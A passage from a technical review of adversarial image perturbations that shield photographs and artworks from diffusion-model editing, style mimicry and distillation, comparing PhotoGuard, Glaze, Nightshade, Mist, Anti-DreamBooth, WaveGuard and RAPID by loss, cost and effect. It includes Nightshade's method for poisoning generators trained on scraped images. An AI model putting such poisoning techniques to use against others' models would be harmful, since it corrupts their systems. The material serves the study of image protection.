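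1. Add the current perturbation, which is zero at the start, to the image and pass the result through the surrogate's encoder.
2. Compute the loss, for example the squared distance between the resulting latent and a target latent.
3. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the encoder to find whether a slightly higher color value at each point would raise or lower the loss.
4. Change every color value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the loss.
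5. Where the total change now exceeds 16/255, cut it back to 16/255, and keep every color value within the valid range. Then return to step 1.

With step size $s$, the update is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-b,\,b]}\left(\delta_k - s\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_k)\right)\right).$$

A color value can reach its limit in eight steps. The other 192 steps let the loop undo changes that no longer help because the rest of the image has changed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, usually of the full size $b$, which is faster but less precise.

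Each step in computing a perturbation depends on the result of the previous step, so a defender who buys more processors can protect more images at once but can't get any single image ready much sooner.

### Pulling the latent toward a target

The loop works with any loss that has a usable gradient, and the 2023 tools differ mainly in which loss they use. *DCT-Shield* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs, sorts the methods by whether the loss involves the encoder's latent, the denoiser's noise prediction, or both.

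The tool that Salman and colleagues built, PhotoGuard, protects personal photographs from AI editing. In one of their examples, somebody downloads a picture of two men watching tennis and turns it into a wedding photo. The simpler version of PhotoGuard uses the loss

$$\|\hat{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|^2,$$

where $z_{\text{target}}$ is the latent of, say, a plain gray image. To the editing model, the protected photograph then resembles a gray picture, and the edit comes out unrealistic. The model still follows the prompt, though, so the two men still end up in wedding suits.

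A stronger version runs the photograph through the whole editing model $f$ and minimizes $\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2$. It lowered the average SSIM between edits from 0.58 to 0.50, and in the tennis example the suits disappeared. But backpropagation has to pass through every denoising step, which needed more memory than a 40 GB Nvidia A100 has, so the team used only a few of the steps. *MIRAGE* (2026), which also concerns image editing, gives this memory requirement as the reason later methods concentrated on the encoder.

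Glaze protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune a generator on the artist's work. Its developers argue that PhotoGuard's kind of loss wastes much of the budget on objects and layout, which an imitator can get elsewhere. Glaze therefore starts by using Stable Diffusion to redraw the artwork in a different style $T$, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting. If $\Omega(x,T)$ is the redrawn version and $\Phi$ the encoder or feature extractor of a public generator, the loss is

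$$\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 + \lambda \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x) - p,\; 0\right).$$

The original and the redrawn version show the same scene, so the first term mostly shifts the style. The second term, which replaces the hard limit on each pixel, is zero until the LPIPS distance from the original exceeds $p$ (0.05 in the main tests) and grows from there. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art.

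*Nightshade* (2023) uses nearly the same loss for a more aggressive purpose, to make a generator trained on scraped pictures get a particular word wrong. To attack the word "dog", the tool alters real photographs of dogs so that their latents move toward those of generated cats. The photographs still match their captions to a person, but a model trained on enough of them draws cats when asked for dogs. On four generators, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time with 200 altered images.

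Nightshade also supports the idea that perturbations do more harm when they push many images the same way. According to the paper, clean pictures of dogs vary so much that the weight changes they cause partly cancel. Nightshade therefore uses very typical cat pictures as targets, so that the altered images reinforce one another. The same attack built with Glaze's perturbations took about 800 images.

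The choice of target image affects how well the protection works, even when the loss stays the same. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) tested four target images on paintings by Van Gogh, using DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures. The imitations had an FID of 274 without protection, 326 with a black target and 498 with a photograph of a building. Liang and Wu recommend targets with strong contrast, though four images are too few to establish a rule. The result also affects how to read later comparisons, because Wang and colleagues gave PhotoGuard a black target when they adapted it as a baseline for RAPID.

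### Raising the denoising error

AdvDM, the tool in *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), needs no target. Its developers wanted to make a painting look improbable to a diffusion model, so that the model could not extract its style. Nobody can compute that probability directly, but the ordinary training loss is an upper bound on its negative logarithm. AdvDM therefore looks for the perturbation that makes the denoiser's guesses as bad as possible:

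$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t \hat{E}(x+\delta) + \sigma_t\epsilon,\; t,\; \tau(y))\|^2\,\right].$$

A substitute's owner minimizes this same expression, but here the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the image changes. Averaging over all noise levels and noise samples would take too much computation, so each step draws one of each, computes the gradient for that pair, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases the expression. This makes the gradients noisy, but over many steps they cover a range of noise levels and samples.

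Liang and colleagues mostly tested AdvDM against textual inversion, which leaves a generator's weights unchanged and learns a new word vector for the object or style in a few pictures. In a test on airplane photographs, the generated images had an FID of 54.0 without protection. A perturbation budget of 2/255 made almost no difference (54.5), 4/255 raised the score to 117, and the default of 8/255 raised it to 186. Increasing the budget to 32/255 added only 54 more points, so most of the benefit was already present at the default.

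Someone who trains a substitute does change the weights, which makes AdvDM's setting a poor match. The *Mist* paper offers a small comparison. Liang and Wu combined the two approaches in a single objective,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|^2 - \|\hat{E}(x+\delta) - \hat{E}(m)\|\,\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the noised latent of the protected image, $m$ the target image and $w$ a weight, and they also tested each part alone. Higher FID means worse imitations.

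| Loss | Textual inversion (weights fixed) | DreamBooth (weights change) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 238 | 274 |
| Target latent only | 419 | 393 |
| Denoising error only | 466 | 376 |
| Both, with the default weight | 371 | 445 |

The denoising loss worked better when the weights stayed fixed, and the target latent worked slightly better when they changed. The likely reason, as the paper points out, is that fine-tuning methods usually leave the encoder alone, so a perturbation aimed at the encoder still acts on the same network after training. The FID scores come from small sets of generated images, so the gap between 393 and 376 could easily be noise. The combined loss also behaved erratically as $w$ changed. Still, the explanation about the encoder would apply to most substitutes too.

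### Training a surrogate alongside the perturbation

Another way to deal with changing weights is to imitate the training while computing the perturbation. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, did this to protect people from somebody who collects a few photos of them and uses DreamBooth to generate fake ones. Let $\ell(\phi, x)$ be the denoising loss on image $x$ of a model with weights $\phi$. The ideal perturbations $\delta_i$ for photos $x_i$ solve

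$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell(\phi^*, x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell(\phi,\, x_i+\delta_i).$$

This objective seeks a $\delta$ for which a model trained as well as possible on the protected photos has the highest possible error on the clean ones. The full version's inner loss also includes DreamBooth's safeguard against overfitting. An exact solution would require a complete training run for every small change to $\delta$, so the method alternates between updating the perturbation and updating a surrogate model. In each round, it copies the current surrogate, fine-tunes the copy on clean photos of the person, and adjusts $\delta$ by gradient steps that raise the copy's error on the photos to be protected. It then trains the original surrogate on the newly perturbed photos, so the next round starts from a model that has already adapted to them.

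The extra work of alternation brought little clear benefit. Le and colleagues compared it with a surrogate trained only once, on clean photos, using 50 people from each of two collections of face photos. Without protection, a face detector failed to find a face in 7% of the generated images for one collection and 10% for the other. The fixed surrogate raised these rates to 56% and 34%, and alternation raised them to 63% and 31%. Alternation was slightly better on one collection and slightly worse on the other, although Le and colleagues present it as the stronger method.

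The team also tried pulling the model's output toward a single target image, expecting that perturbations with a shared direction would not cancel out. That version had almost no effect, with detection failures at 7% and 6%. A consistent target evidently helps only if the loop can move the model's representation toward it within the budget.

These results also required fairly visible changes. At the default budget, the protected photos had an LPIPS distance of 0.21 from the originals, about four times the 0.05 that Wang and colleagues later set as the threshold for a service. At a fifth of that budget, the distance fell to 0.01, but the detection failure rate was 8%, barely above the rate for unprotected photos. A person who fears fake pictures might accept some visible noise, but a customer paying for images probably would not.

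MetaCloak, published in 2024, belongs to the same family. It uses meta-learning over several surrogates, so the perturbation depends less on any one of them.

The table lists what each tool was for and the settings its developers used. Anti-DreamBooth's row describes the alternating version.

| Tool | Purpose | What the loss does | Steps | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Keep others from editing personal photos | Pulls the latent toward a gray image | 200 | 16/255 |
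| Glaze | Keep others from imitating an artist's style | Pulls the latent toward the same work in another style | 500 | LPIPS 0.05 |
| Nightshade | Corrupt models trained on scraped pictures | Pulls the latent toward a different subject | 500 | LPIPS 0.07 |
| Mist | Keep others from imitating paintings | Combines a target latent with the denoising error | 100 | 17/255 |
| AdvDM | Keep others from imitating paintings | Raises the denoising error | 40 | 8/255 |
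| Anti-DreamBooth | Prevent fake photos of a person | Raises the error of a surrogate trained alongside | 50 | 0.05 |

Most tests of these methods used early versions of Stable Diffusion, and later work has found ways around several of them. Salman and colleagues warned that PhotoGuard might fail on future models, and suggested that companies train new generators so that old perturbations still work on them. That would require the generator's developer to cooperate, which a provider cannot expect from somebody copying its service.

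### What one image costs

None of the tools needed to be fast. Nightshade took an average of 94 seconds per image on an Nvidia Titan RTX, and Glaze took 1.2 minutes on the same kind of card or 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. With Glaze on that card, a painter could protect 30 pictures in 36 minutes and never repeat the work. On an A100, Anti-DreamBooth took 2 minutes to protect one person's set of four photos with the fixed surrogate and 5 minutes with alternation.

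A service has to run the same calculation for every picture it sells, while the customer waits. Wang and colleagues measured this overhead for 1024 by 1024 pixel images on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

| Method | Steps | Added time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 4.53 s | 33.1 GB |
| PhotoGuard | 200 | 118.94 s | 33.6 GB |
| Glaze | 200 | 120.15 s | 33.6 GB |
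| Nightshade | 200 | 120.27 s | 33.6 GB |
| RAPID | 0 | 0 s | 0 GB |

The three longer runs took almost the same time because they repeat nearly the same loop with different targets. Glaze also has to redraw each picture in another style, but this step seems to have either added very little time or been left out of the measurement. The Glaze and Nightshade developers used 500 steps, which would take about five minutes at this rate.

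FGSM's single step should take far less than the reported 4.53 seconds, since a 200-step run averages 0.6 seconds per step. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which loss they used for FGSM. If the loss was similar, the numbers fit a fixed overhead of about 4 seconds per run plus 0.57 seconds per step. Loading or preparing the surrogate could account for the overhead, and a live service would keep the surrogate loaded. FGSM might instead have used a loss that takes longer to compute, although it used about as much memory as the other methods.

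AdvDM's timings show no such fixed overhead. On an RTX A4000, Liang and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for 10 steps, 6.3 for 40 and 166.6 for 1,000, or between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds per step. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, so the absolute times are a poor guide to those of a modern service, but the running time of a well-prepared loop can evidently be nearly proportional to the number of steps.

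In the same experiment, 10 steps raised the FID on airplane images from 54 to 123, 40 steps raised it to 186, and the full 1,000 steps raised it to only 212. Ten steps therefore had about half the effect of 40. A provider could use a shorter loop to save most of the cost of a long one and keep some of the protection, and the FGSM row probably overstates the cost of the cheapest version.

Gao and colleagues measured a different set of methods on 512 by 512 pixel images. CosAttack, from 2025, is an iterative method based on shifting the angle of an image's latent. AdvWM and WaveGuard each use a trained network to produce the perturbation in one pass.

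| Method | Images per batch | Time per batch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 1 | 20.41 s | 20.41 s |
| CosAttack | 1 | 17.72 s | 17.72 s |
| AdvWM | 4 | 0.11 s | 0.030 s |
| WaveGuard | 4 | 0.10 s | 0.025 s |

The last column slightly overstates the speed of the two networks. WaveGuard finishes four images every 0.10 seconds, so a customer waits at least 0.10 seconds for the batch, and longer if the service has to collect four requests first. WaveGuard is still far faster than Mist, with about 800 times the throughput and about 1/200 of the time from start to finish. Mist might also gain some speed from batching.

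The two sets of measurements aren't directly comparable, so they don't show, for example, that Mist is six times as fast as PhotoGuard. The images in the first set have four times as many pixels, and Gao and colleagues don't state which card they used for timing or how many steps they gave Mist and CosAttack. If Mist ran for its usual 100 steps, the differences in resolution and step count alone would account for about an eightfold difference in running time.

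### A million images a day

Suppose a service produces one million images a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of GPUs needed just to add the perturbations is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \text{seconds per image}}{86{,}400}.$$

| Method | Image size | Seconds per image | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-step loop | 1024 × 1024 | 120 | about 1,390 |
| FGSM | 1024 × 1024 | 4.53 | about 52 |
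| Mist | 512 × 512 | 20.41 | about 236 |
| WaveGuard | 512 × 512 | 0.025 | under one |

These are minimums for GPUs that run constantly, and a real service would need more to handle busy hours. The rows for smaller images assume the GPU used in those tests, whose model is not stated. If WaveGuard's processing time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, it would need slightly more than one GPU at the larger size. If FGSM's 4.53 seconds included a fixed overhead that a live service could avoid, it would need about seven GPUs instead of 52.

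Cost alone might not rule out the long loop. It uses a thirtieth of a GPU-hour per image, or about 3 cents at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. For comparison, each edited image kept in Pico-Banana-400K cost about 26 cents. Three cents would hurt a provider that sells cheap images in bulk, but an expensive service could perhaps absorb it.

The delay is harder to accept because more hardware does little to reduce it. With 1,390 GPUs the service keeps up with demand, but every customer still waits two extra minutes. Sending the clean picture first and the protected one later would defeat the purpose, because a distiller would save the clean one. FGSM's delay of 4.53 seconds is more tolerable but still noticeable in an interactive product.

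Memory is a further constraint because backpropagation needs the intermediate results from every layer, and these are large in an image encoder. The first layers of the Stable Diffusion family's encoders, for example, produce 128 numbers for every pixel. At 1024 by 1024, the output of one such layer takes up more than half a gigabyte in 32-bit precision. The program can discard these results after each step, which is why 200 steps need about as much memory as one. With 33 GB in use, an RTX A6000 has no room to process a second image at the same time and might not have room for the service's own generator, so the provider may need separate machines for protection.

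RAPID adds none of this overhead when serving images, because its altered decoder is the same size as the original. The extra computation happens during training instead. Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours that took, but for each dataset they made five passes over 5,000 images, one image at a time, for a total of 25,000 updates.

If each update took as long as one step of the per-image loop, the training would take about four hours on one GPU. It would probably take longer, because each update also runs the service's decoder and the surrogate's decoder. Even ten times the estimate, about 40 GPU-hours, would be far less than the 33,000 GPU-hours a 200-step loop would use each day for a million images. The provider would have to repeat the training after replacing its decoder, and perhaps when substitutes begin to use a new kind of encoder. WaveGuard also needs training before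 use, and Gao and colleagues don't report how long that takes either.

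## A separate network that perturbs each image in one pass

A gradient loop computes each picture's perturbation from scratch, even after processing thousands of similar pictures. A provider can instead train a network once to output a perturbation for any picture. Training requires gradients and a surrogate, but each image then takes a single forward pass, which is why WaveGuard is so much faster than Mist.

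The loop searches for the best $\delta$ for one image. A perturbation network $G_\theta$ replaces $\delta$ with $G_\theta(x)$, and its training searches for weights that work well on average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,L(x + G_\theta(x))\,\right].$$

The loss $L$ can be the same as in the loop. The only change is that backpropagation continues past the pixels into the weights $\theta$.

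### Earlier perturbation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, proposed training a separate network to perturb images so that they mislead a classifier. They took the idea from style transfer, where a trained network had already replaced slow gradient descent on each image. Their experiments also illustrate the risk of relying on a surrogate. A network trained against one classifier of handwritten digits fooled that classifier 82.5% of the time, but four others only 8% to 29% of the time.

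In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) applied the method to training data. Their network alters images so that a classifier trained on them performs poorly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, accuracy on clean test images fell from 77% to 29%, although no color value changed by more than about 8/255. The classifiers had largely learned to predict labels from the noise. When given the noise without the picture, they still chose the right label at least 73% of the time on all three datasets in the study. An image generator can't rely on this shortcut, because it has to learn to reproduce the picture and not just a label.

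*Watermark-embedded Adversarial Examples for Copyright Protection against Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Takahashi and Kataoka, 2024) introduces AdvWM, the earlier method closest to WaveGuard. AdvWM aims to protect artists by making any model that imitates a painting print the artist's name across the result. Its network takes the painting $x$ and a watermark $m$, the name in white on black, and outputs a perturbation that is added to $x$ to give the protected image $x'$. The network is trained with three losses. The first pulls the latent of $x'$ toward the latent of the watermark. The second penalizes large perturbations, especially where the letters are, since the name would otherwise show in the protected painting. The third comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell protected paintings from originals, while the first is trained to produce protected paintings that the discriminator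 classifies as originals.

With only the latent loss, the protected paintings were very noisy, with a PSNR of 13.1. Using all three losses raised the PSNR to 30.1 but removed much of the protection. The FID of the imitations fell from 565 to 246, compared with 121 for unprotected paintings.

Zhu and colleagues call the threshold in AdvWM's size penalty a bound, but their PSNR figures show that it isn't a hard limit. If no color value changed by more than 20/255, PSNR would be at least 22.1 dB, but they report 17.5 dB. At 2/255 the minimum would be 42.1 dB, and they report 40.1 dB. The network evidently exceeded the threshold whenever doing so reduced the other losses by more than it increased the penalty.

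Phan, Huang and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Shield*, have the network alter the latent instead of the pixels. An encoder turns the picture into a latent $z$, a small U-Net changes it, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. A final step cuts back any color value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. There is no target image. Training maximizes

$$\|\hat{E}(x') - z\|^2 + \beta\,\|U(\hat{E}(x')) - U(z)\|^2,$$

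where $U$ is the denoiser, so both the latent and the denoiser's output move away from what the clean picture would give.

These networks need very different amounts of training data. AdvWM did almost as well with 10 training images as with 100, though each of its networks worked for only one watermark. Phan and colleagues could not train their network on 150 photographs. One possible reason is that a fixed target sets the direction of the change, while with a loss that rewards any movement, the network has to find a direction that works on many pictures.

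### What a single pass gives up

The loop can refine each image's perturbation over 100 or 200 steps, measuring the effect as it goes, but a network has to produce the perturbation in one pass. Phan and colleagues built a loop and a network with the same objective and found little difference. DreamBooth imitations of paintings had an FID of 245 without protection, 321 with the loop and 318 with the network, where a higher FID means stronger protection. But the loop was still improving when it stopped at 200 steps. In a test on faces, where a higher score also means stronger protection, the network reached 140, while the loop reached 152 after 200 steps and 180 after 400.

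*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) found a larger loss. It used a stronger objective, described below, and produced the perturbation in several ways. The scores are for imitations of ten painters, and a lower CSD means the imitation reproduced less of the painter's style.

| How the perturbation is produced | CSD |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.414 |
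| One fixed perturbation, added to every image | 0.356 |
| A network, in one forward pass | 0.228 |
| A loop of 100 steps | 0.157 |
| A diffusion model, in 50 denoising steps | 0.145 |

The single pass kept about 72% of the loop's effect, and the fixed perturbation kept about 23%. The last row is the team's own method, which generates the perturbation gradually, the way an image generator produces a picture. It takes about a second per image, so a provider that can accept that delay could recover the effect the single pass loses.

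*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) presents FastProtect, a method that falls between using a fixed perturbation and using a network that generates one for each image. FastProtect stores several perturbations, each trained for one cluster of similar latents, and adds the one that matches the incoming image.

Training the network only to copy a loop's results works badly. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting your portraits*, trained a one-pass network on 70,000 photographs of faces to raise the denoising error. It sometimes left faint grids on the pictures, so they added a term that pulled its output toward perturbations computed by Anti-DreamBooth. That reduced the grids, but a network trained on the added term alone didn't protect the pictures. Park and colleagues saw something similar with their diffusion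 model. Its CSD was 0.270 after copying the loop, 0.310 after training on the objective from scratch, and 0.145 after copying the loop and then training on the objective. WaveGuard is trained only on its objective, so copying a loop first might improve it.

### WaveGuard step by step

WaveGuard keeps AdvWM's general plan but drops the discriminator and adds a hard limit and a wavelet transform. It protects a 512 by 512 pixel image as follows.

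1. It stacks the picture's three color channels on three more from a target image $m$, giving six numbers per pixel. The target is a fixed black-and-white image. AdvWM needed this second input because its watermark changed from artist to artist. With a target that never changes, it is probably a holdover.
2. A U-Net processes the stack. Its encoder shrinks the grid in stages to 32 by 32 positions, with 128 numbers at each, and its decoder enlarges it again to full size. Skip connections carry information from the encoder's stages straight across to decoder stages of the same size.
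3. The last layer outputs a number $h$ for every color value. The function tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by the budget $\epsilon = 8/255$ gives the perturbation.
4. WaveGuard adds the perturbation to the picture and clips the sum to the valid range.

The last two steps amount to

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\tanh(h), \qquad \tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta,\,0,\,1).$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an $h$ of 0.5 changes the color value by 3.7 levels, and an $h$ of 5 changes it by just under 8. Clipping affects only values near the ends of the scale. For example, a value of 252 that should rise by 7 stops at 255. Feng and colleagues used the same tanh layer in 2019.

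### The wavelet split

Inside the U-Net, WaveGuard repeatedly separates coarse structure from fine detail with the Haar wavelet transform. This applies two small filters to neighboring numbers:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}[1,\;1], \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}[-1,\;1].$$

The first filter adds two neighbors and the second takes their difference. Applying them along the rows and then along the columns turns every 2 by 2 patch into four new numbers. Take the patch

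$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 12\\ 14 & 16\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (10 + 12 + 14 + 16) / 2 | 26 |
| Right minus left | (12 + 16 − 10 − 14) / 2 | 2 |
| Bottom minus top | (14 + 16 − 10 − 12) / 2 | 4 |
| Diagonal | (10 + 16 − 12 − 14) / 2 | 0 |

The average term is twice the true average of 13 because of how the filters are scaled. The four terms are enough to rebuild the patch exactly. For example, the bottom right number is (26 + 2 + 4 + 0) / 2 = 16. A flat patch of four 13s would also have an average term of 26, but its three differences would be zero. Across a whole image, the average terms form a half-size version that contains the low frequencies, while the difference terms contain the high frequencies, which are the edges and texture.

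WaveGuard applies the transform to the feature maps inside its encoder, at four successive sizes. It adds the low frequencies back into later encoder stages so that the features stay aligned with the picture's layout as the grid shrinks. It sends the high frequencies directly to the decoder, because each position at the encoder's narrowest point covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and much of the detail within the block is lost. The decoder merges the high frequencies with its own features by running the transform in reverse, which lets the perturbation follow the picture's edges and texture.

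The routing comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues' *WaveGAN* (2022), a model that creates new pictures of a category, such as a flower species, from a few examples. They argue that networks learn coarse structure first and neglect detail, which makes generated pictures blurry. The benefit might not carry over to WaveGuard, because its decoder produces only a faint perturbation, while WaveGAN's has to draw a complete picture.

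### The two losses

The main loss pulls the protected picture's latent toward the target's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\,\|\hat{E}(t(\tilde{x})) - \hat{E}(t(m))\|^2\,\right].$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the frozen encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and $t$ is a random transformation of the kind a picture may undergo after release. The transformation includes JPEG compression (quality 30 to 95) with probability one half and, independently, a Gaussian blur with probability one half, so about a quarter of the pictures reach the encoder unchanged. Averaging over such transformations should favor perturbations that survive them. In Gao and colleagues' test, the averaging helped against blur but made almost no difference against JPEG.

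The other loss is a hinge penalty on the size of the perturbation:

$$\max\left(0,\; \|M \odot \delta\|_2 - c\right), \qquad M = 1 + w\,\bar{m}.$$

It is zero until the perturbation's total size passes the threshold $c$, then grows. The map $M$ gives extra weight to places where the target is bright ($\bar{m}$ is the target reduced to one channel), because the perturbation tends to carry a visible trace of the target's shape.

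The hard limit already restricts how much each color value can change, so the hinge mainly controls how many values change by close to that limit. WaveGuard's average PSNR of 36.2 corresponds to a typical change of about 4 levels, or half the limit.

Training takes 200 passes over about 500 paintings in batches of 8, or about 12,600 updates. It does not use the denoiser.

### Which design choices matter

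Gao and colleagues tested three variations of the design. For each, they fine-tuned substitutes on the protected outputs with DreamBooth, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the surrogate encoder was the same as the substitute's. Without protection, CSD was 0.830 and ArtFID was 17.8. A higher ArtFID is better for the defender.

| Version | PSNR | CSD | ArtFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full WaveGuard | 36.2 | 0.640 | 24.9 |
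| Without the low-frequency route | 35.8 | 0.694 | 24.2 |
| Without the high-frequency route | 36.2 | 0.704 | 23.0 |
| Without the wavelet module | 36.0 | 0.706 | 23.5 |
| With a high-contrast target, as in Mist | 35.5 | 0.590 | 25.1 |
| Trained on generated images | 36.0 | 0.727 | 23.5 |

Removing the wavelet module raised CSD from 0.640 to 0.706, an increase equal to about a third of WaveGuard's total effect. Removing either route alone weakened the defense nearly as much. The routes may only work together, or the differences may be partly due to chance. The paper reports one result per version, and in two of its other tests the full WaveGuard scored 0.613 and 0.663 at the same budget, a difference almost as large as the wavelet module's effect.

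The high-frequency route also didn't serve its stated purpose. Gao and colleagues justify it as a way to keep released images free of visible artifacts, but removing it hardly changed PSNR or LPIPS and instead weakened the protection.

The high-contrast target lowered CSD to 0.590, in line with the *Mist* paper's advice to use strong contrast, but ArtFID barely changed. The target also lowered PSNR by 0.75 decibels, so some of the gain in CSD may come from a larger perturbation. Ahn and colleagues found that the best target depends on the image. A target with few repetitions of its pattern worked on images with simple textures and failed on complex ones, while a highly repetitive target did the reverse. FastProtect therefore chooses among three targets for each image. WaveGuard could do the same with little change, since its network already takes the target as an input and AdvWM trained one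 network on several watermarks.

The network protected images better when it was trained on real paintings than on generated pictures, although generated pictures are what a service releases. The CSD was 0.640 with real paintings and 0.727 with generated ones (lower is better). Both sets had about 500 images, so quantity can't explain the difference. Generated pictures in one artist's style may resemble one another more than the artist's actual works do, which would give the network less variety to learn from, but the paper doesn't test this. In these results, the choice of training images mattered more than the wavelets. A provider would therefore have to test real images too, even though its own outputs are free and unlimited.

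### What the limit of 8/255 guarantees

The tanh layer guarantees that no color value changes by more than 8 levels out of 255. This limit holds for every picture, including kinds absent from the training data and pictures on which the network performs badly, because it follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, not from training. AdvWM's penalty does not guarantee a limit. The provider can also tighten WaveGuard's limit by lowering $\epsilon$, without changing the rest of the network. However, saving WaveGuard's output as a JPEG can move some values past the limit.

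Perturbations with the same limit on pixel change can differ in visibility. In tests by Park and colleagues, ten face-protection methods all had a budget of 12/255, but their average LPIPS distances from the originals ranged from 0.174 to 0.244. People also notice small changes more easily on plain surfaces than on busy ones, so a perturbation that is invisible in foliage may show in a clear sky. Ahn and colleagues identify cartoons and illustrations as difficult cases, and FastProtect weakens its perturbation wherever an LPIPS map indicates that it would be visible. WaveGuard's weight map depends only on the target, so its size penalty does not depend on whether an area is sky or foliage.

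The limit also doesn't measure how much the perturbation harms a substitute. Park and colleagues ran the same loop with two objectives, both based on the denoiser's error on the protected picture. One tried to make this error equal to the error on a target image. Their own objective only pushed the error as far as possible in the target's direction. They scored imitations of faces by how often a face was detectable and how closely it matched the real person, so lower scores mean better protection.

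| Budget | Match the target's error | Push in its direction |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| 4/255 | 0.464 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 0.457 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 0.360 | 0.069 |

At 8/255, the first objective gave no protection, while the second cut the resemblance score by two thirds. This is probably because matching also rewards a smaller error, which is what the person training the imitation wants. WaveGuard's main loss is also a matching loss, but it compares latents rather than denoising errors, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. Training WaveGuard's network on the second objective, with the same budget and paintings, would show how much of its protection depends on the loss.

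## Building the perturbation into the service's image decoder

With WaveGuard, a provider doesn't need the gradient loop but must run an extra network on every finished picture. A latent diffusion service already uses a VAE decoder to produce every pixel. RAPID fine-tunes that decoder before deployment so that it outputs perturbed pictures, with no extra step.

In exchange, the provider gives up some control. A gradient loop can compute a different perturbation for each picture, and WaveGuard's network only produces perturbations. But RAPID must produce all of its perturbations through one change to the decoder's weights, and the decoder must still generate good pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the losses behind PhotoGuard, Glaze and similar tools do much less harm under this restriction, and they designed a different loss for it.

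### The precedent in watermarking

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture carries a hidden 48-bit message. They first trained an extractor, a network that reads these messages, and froze it. The decoder's loss combined the error in the extracted message with the perceptual distance from the picture that the original decoder makes from the same latent. Fine-tuning took 100 updates with four pictures per update, or about a minute on one GPU. Afterward, the extractor read 99% of the bits correctly from unedited pictures. The watermark added no time per image, while four methods that watermark finished pictures took 0.11 to 0.45 seconds per image.

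The watermarked pictures averaged a PSNR of only 30.0 against the original decoder's output, compared with 36.2 for WaveGuard. They still looked natural because the decoder had learned to put the signal in textured areas rather than plain backgrounds.

RAPID keeps this arrangement, but instead of a hidden message, the decoder embeds a perturbation meant to harm a substitute model. This is harder because the distiller chooses the encoder that the perturbation has to affect, whereas the provider owns the extractor that reads a Stable Signature watermark.

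Storing the signal in the decoder also makes a service easier to maintain. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compares watermarks in the decoder with watermarks in the denoiser. Fine-tuning the denoiser can erase a watermark stored there, but it leaves one in the decoder intact. A provider could therefore update its denoiser and keep RAPID's decoder, as long as the new denoiser works in the same latent space.

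Anybody who has the model can replace the decoder. This doesn't matter for a hosted service, but it weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that RAPID could also discourage people from distilling openly released models, since many of those share a VAE whose original decoder is free to download.

### One update for every picture

Let $\theta_0$ be the original decoder's weights and $\Delta\theta$ the update that protects it. A latent $z_i$ then gives a clean picture $x_i = D_{\theta_0}(z_i)$ and a protected picture $\tilde{x}_i = D_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(z_i)$. For a small update, the difference between them is almost linear:

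$$\tilde{x}_i - x_i \approx B_i\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $B_i$ holds the derivative of each color value with respect to each weight. The surrogate's encoder $\hat{E}$ turns this change into a latent shift. If $J_i$ holds the encoder's derivatives, as in the per-image calculation, then

$$\hat{E}(\tilde{x}_i) - \hat{E}(x_i) \approx J_i B_i\,\Delta\theta = A_i\,\Delta\theta.$$

The matrix $A_i$ differs from picture to picture, so each picture still gets its own perturbation. But all the perturbations come from the same $\Delta\theta$, so the provider can't adjust one without changing the others.

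The update also has to stay small, or customers would notice. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of updates that keep the pictures within a chosen visual budget. Wang and colleagues define the reachable set of a loss $L$ at level $\tau$ as

$$\Omega_L(\tau) = \{\Delta\theta \in \mathcal{C} : L(\Delta\theta) \le \tau\}.$$

The set contains every update that keeps the pictures looking right and brings the loss down to $\tau$. The larger the set, the easier it should be to find one of these updates by training.

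PhotoGuard, Glaze and Nightshade all pull latents toward targets. Let $d_i$ be the displacement from picture $i$'s clean latent to its target. Stacking the $A_i$ into one tall matrix $A$ and the $d_i$ into one long vector $d$ gives the average loss over $N$ pictures:

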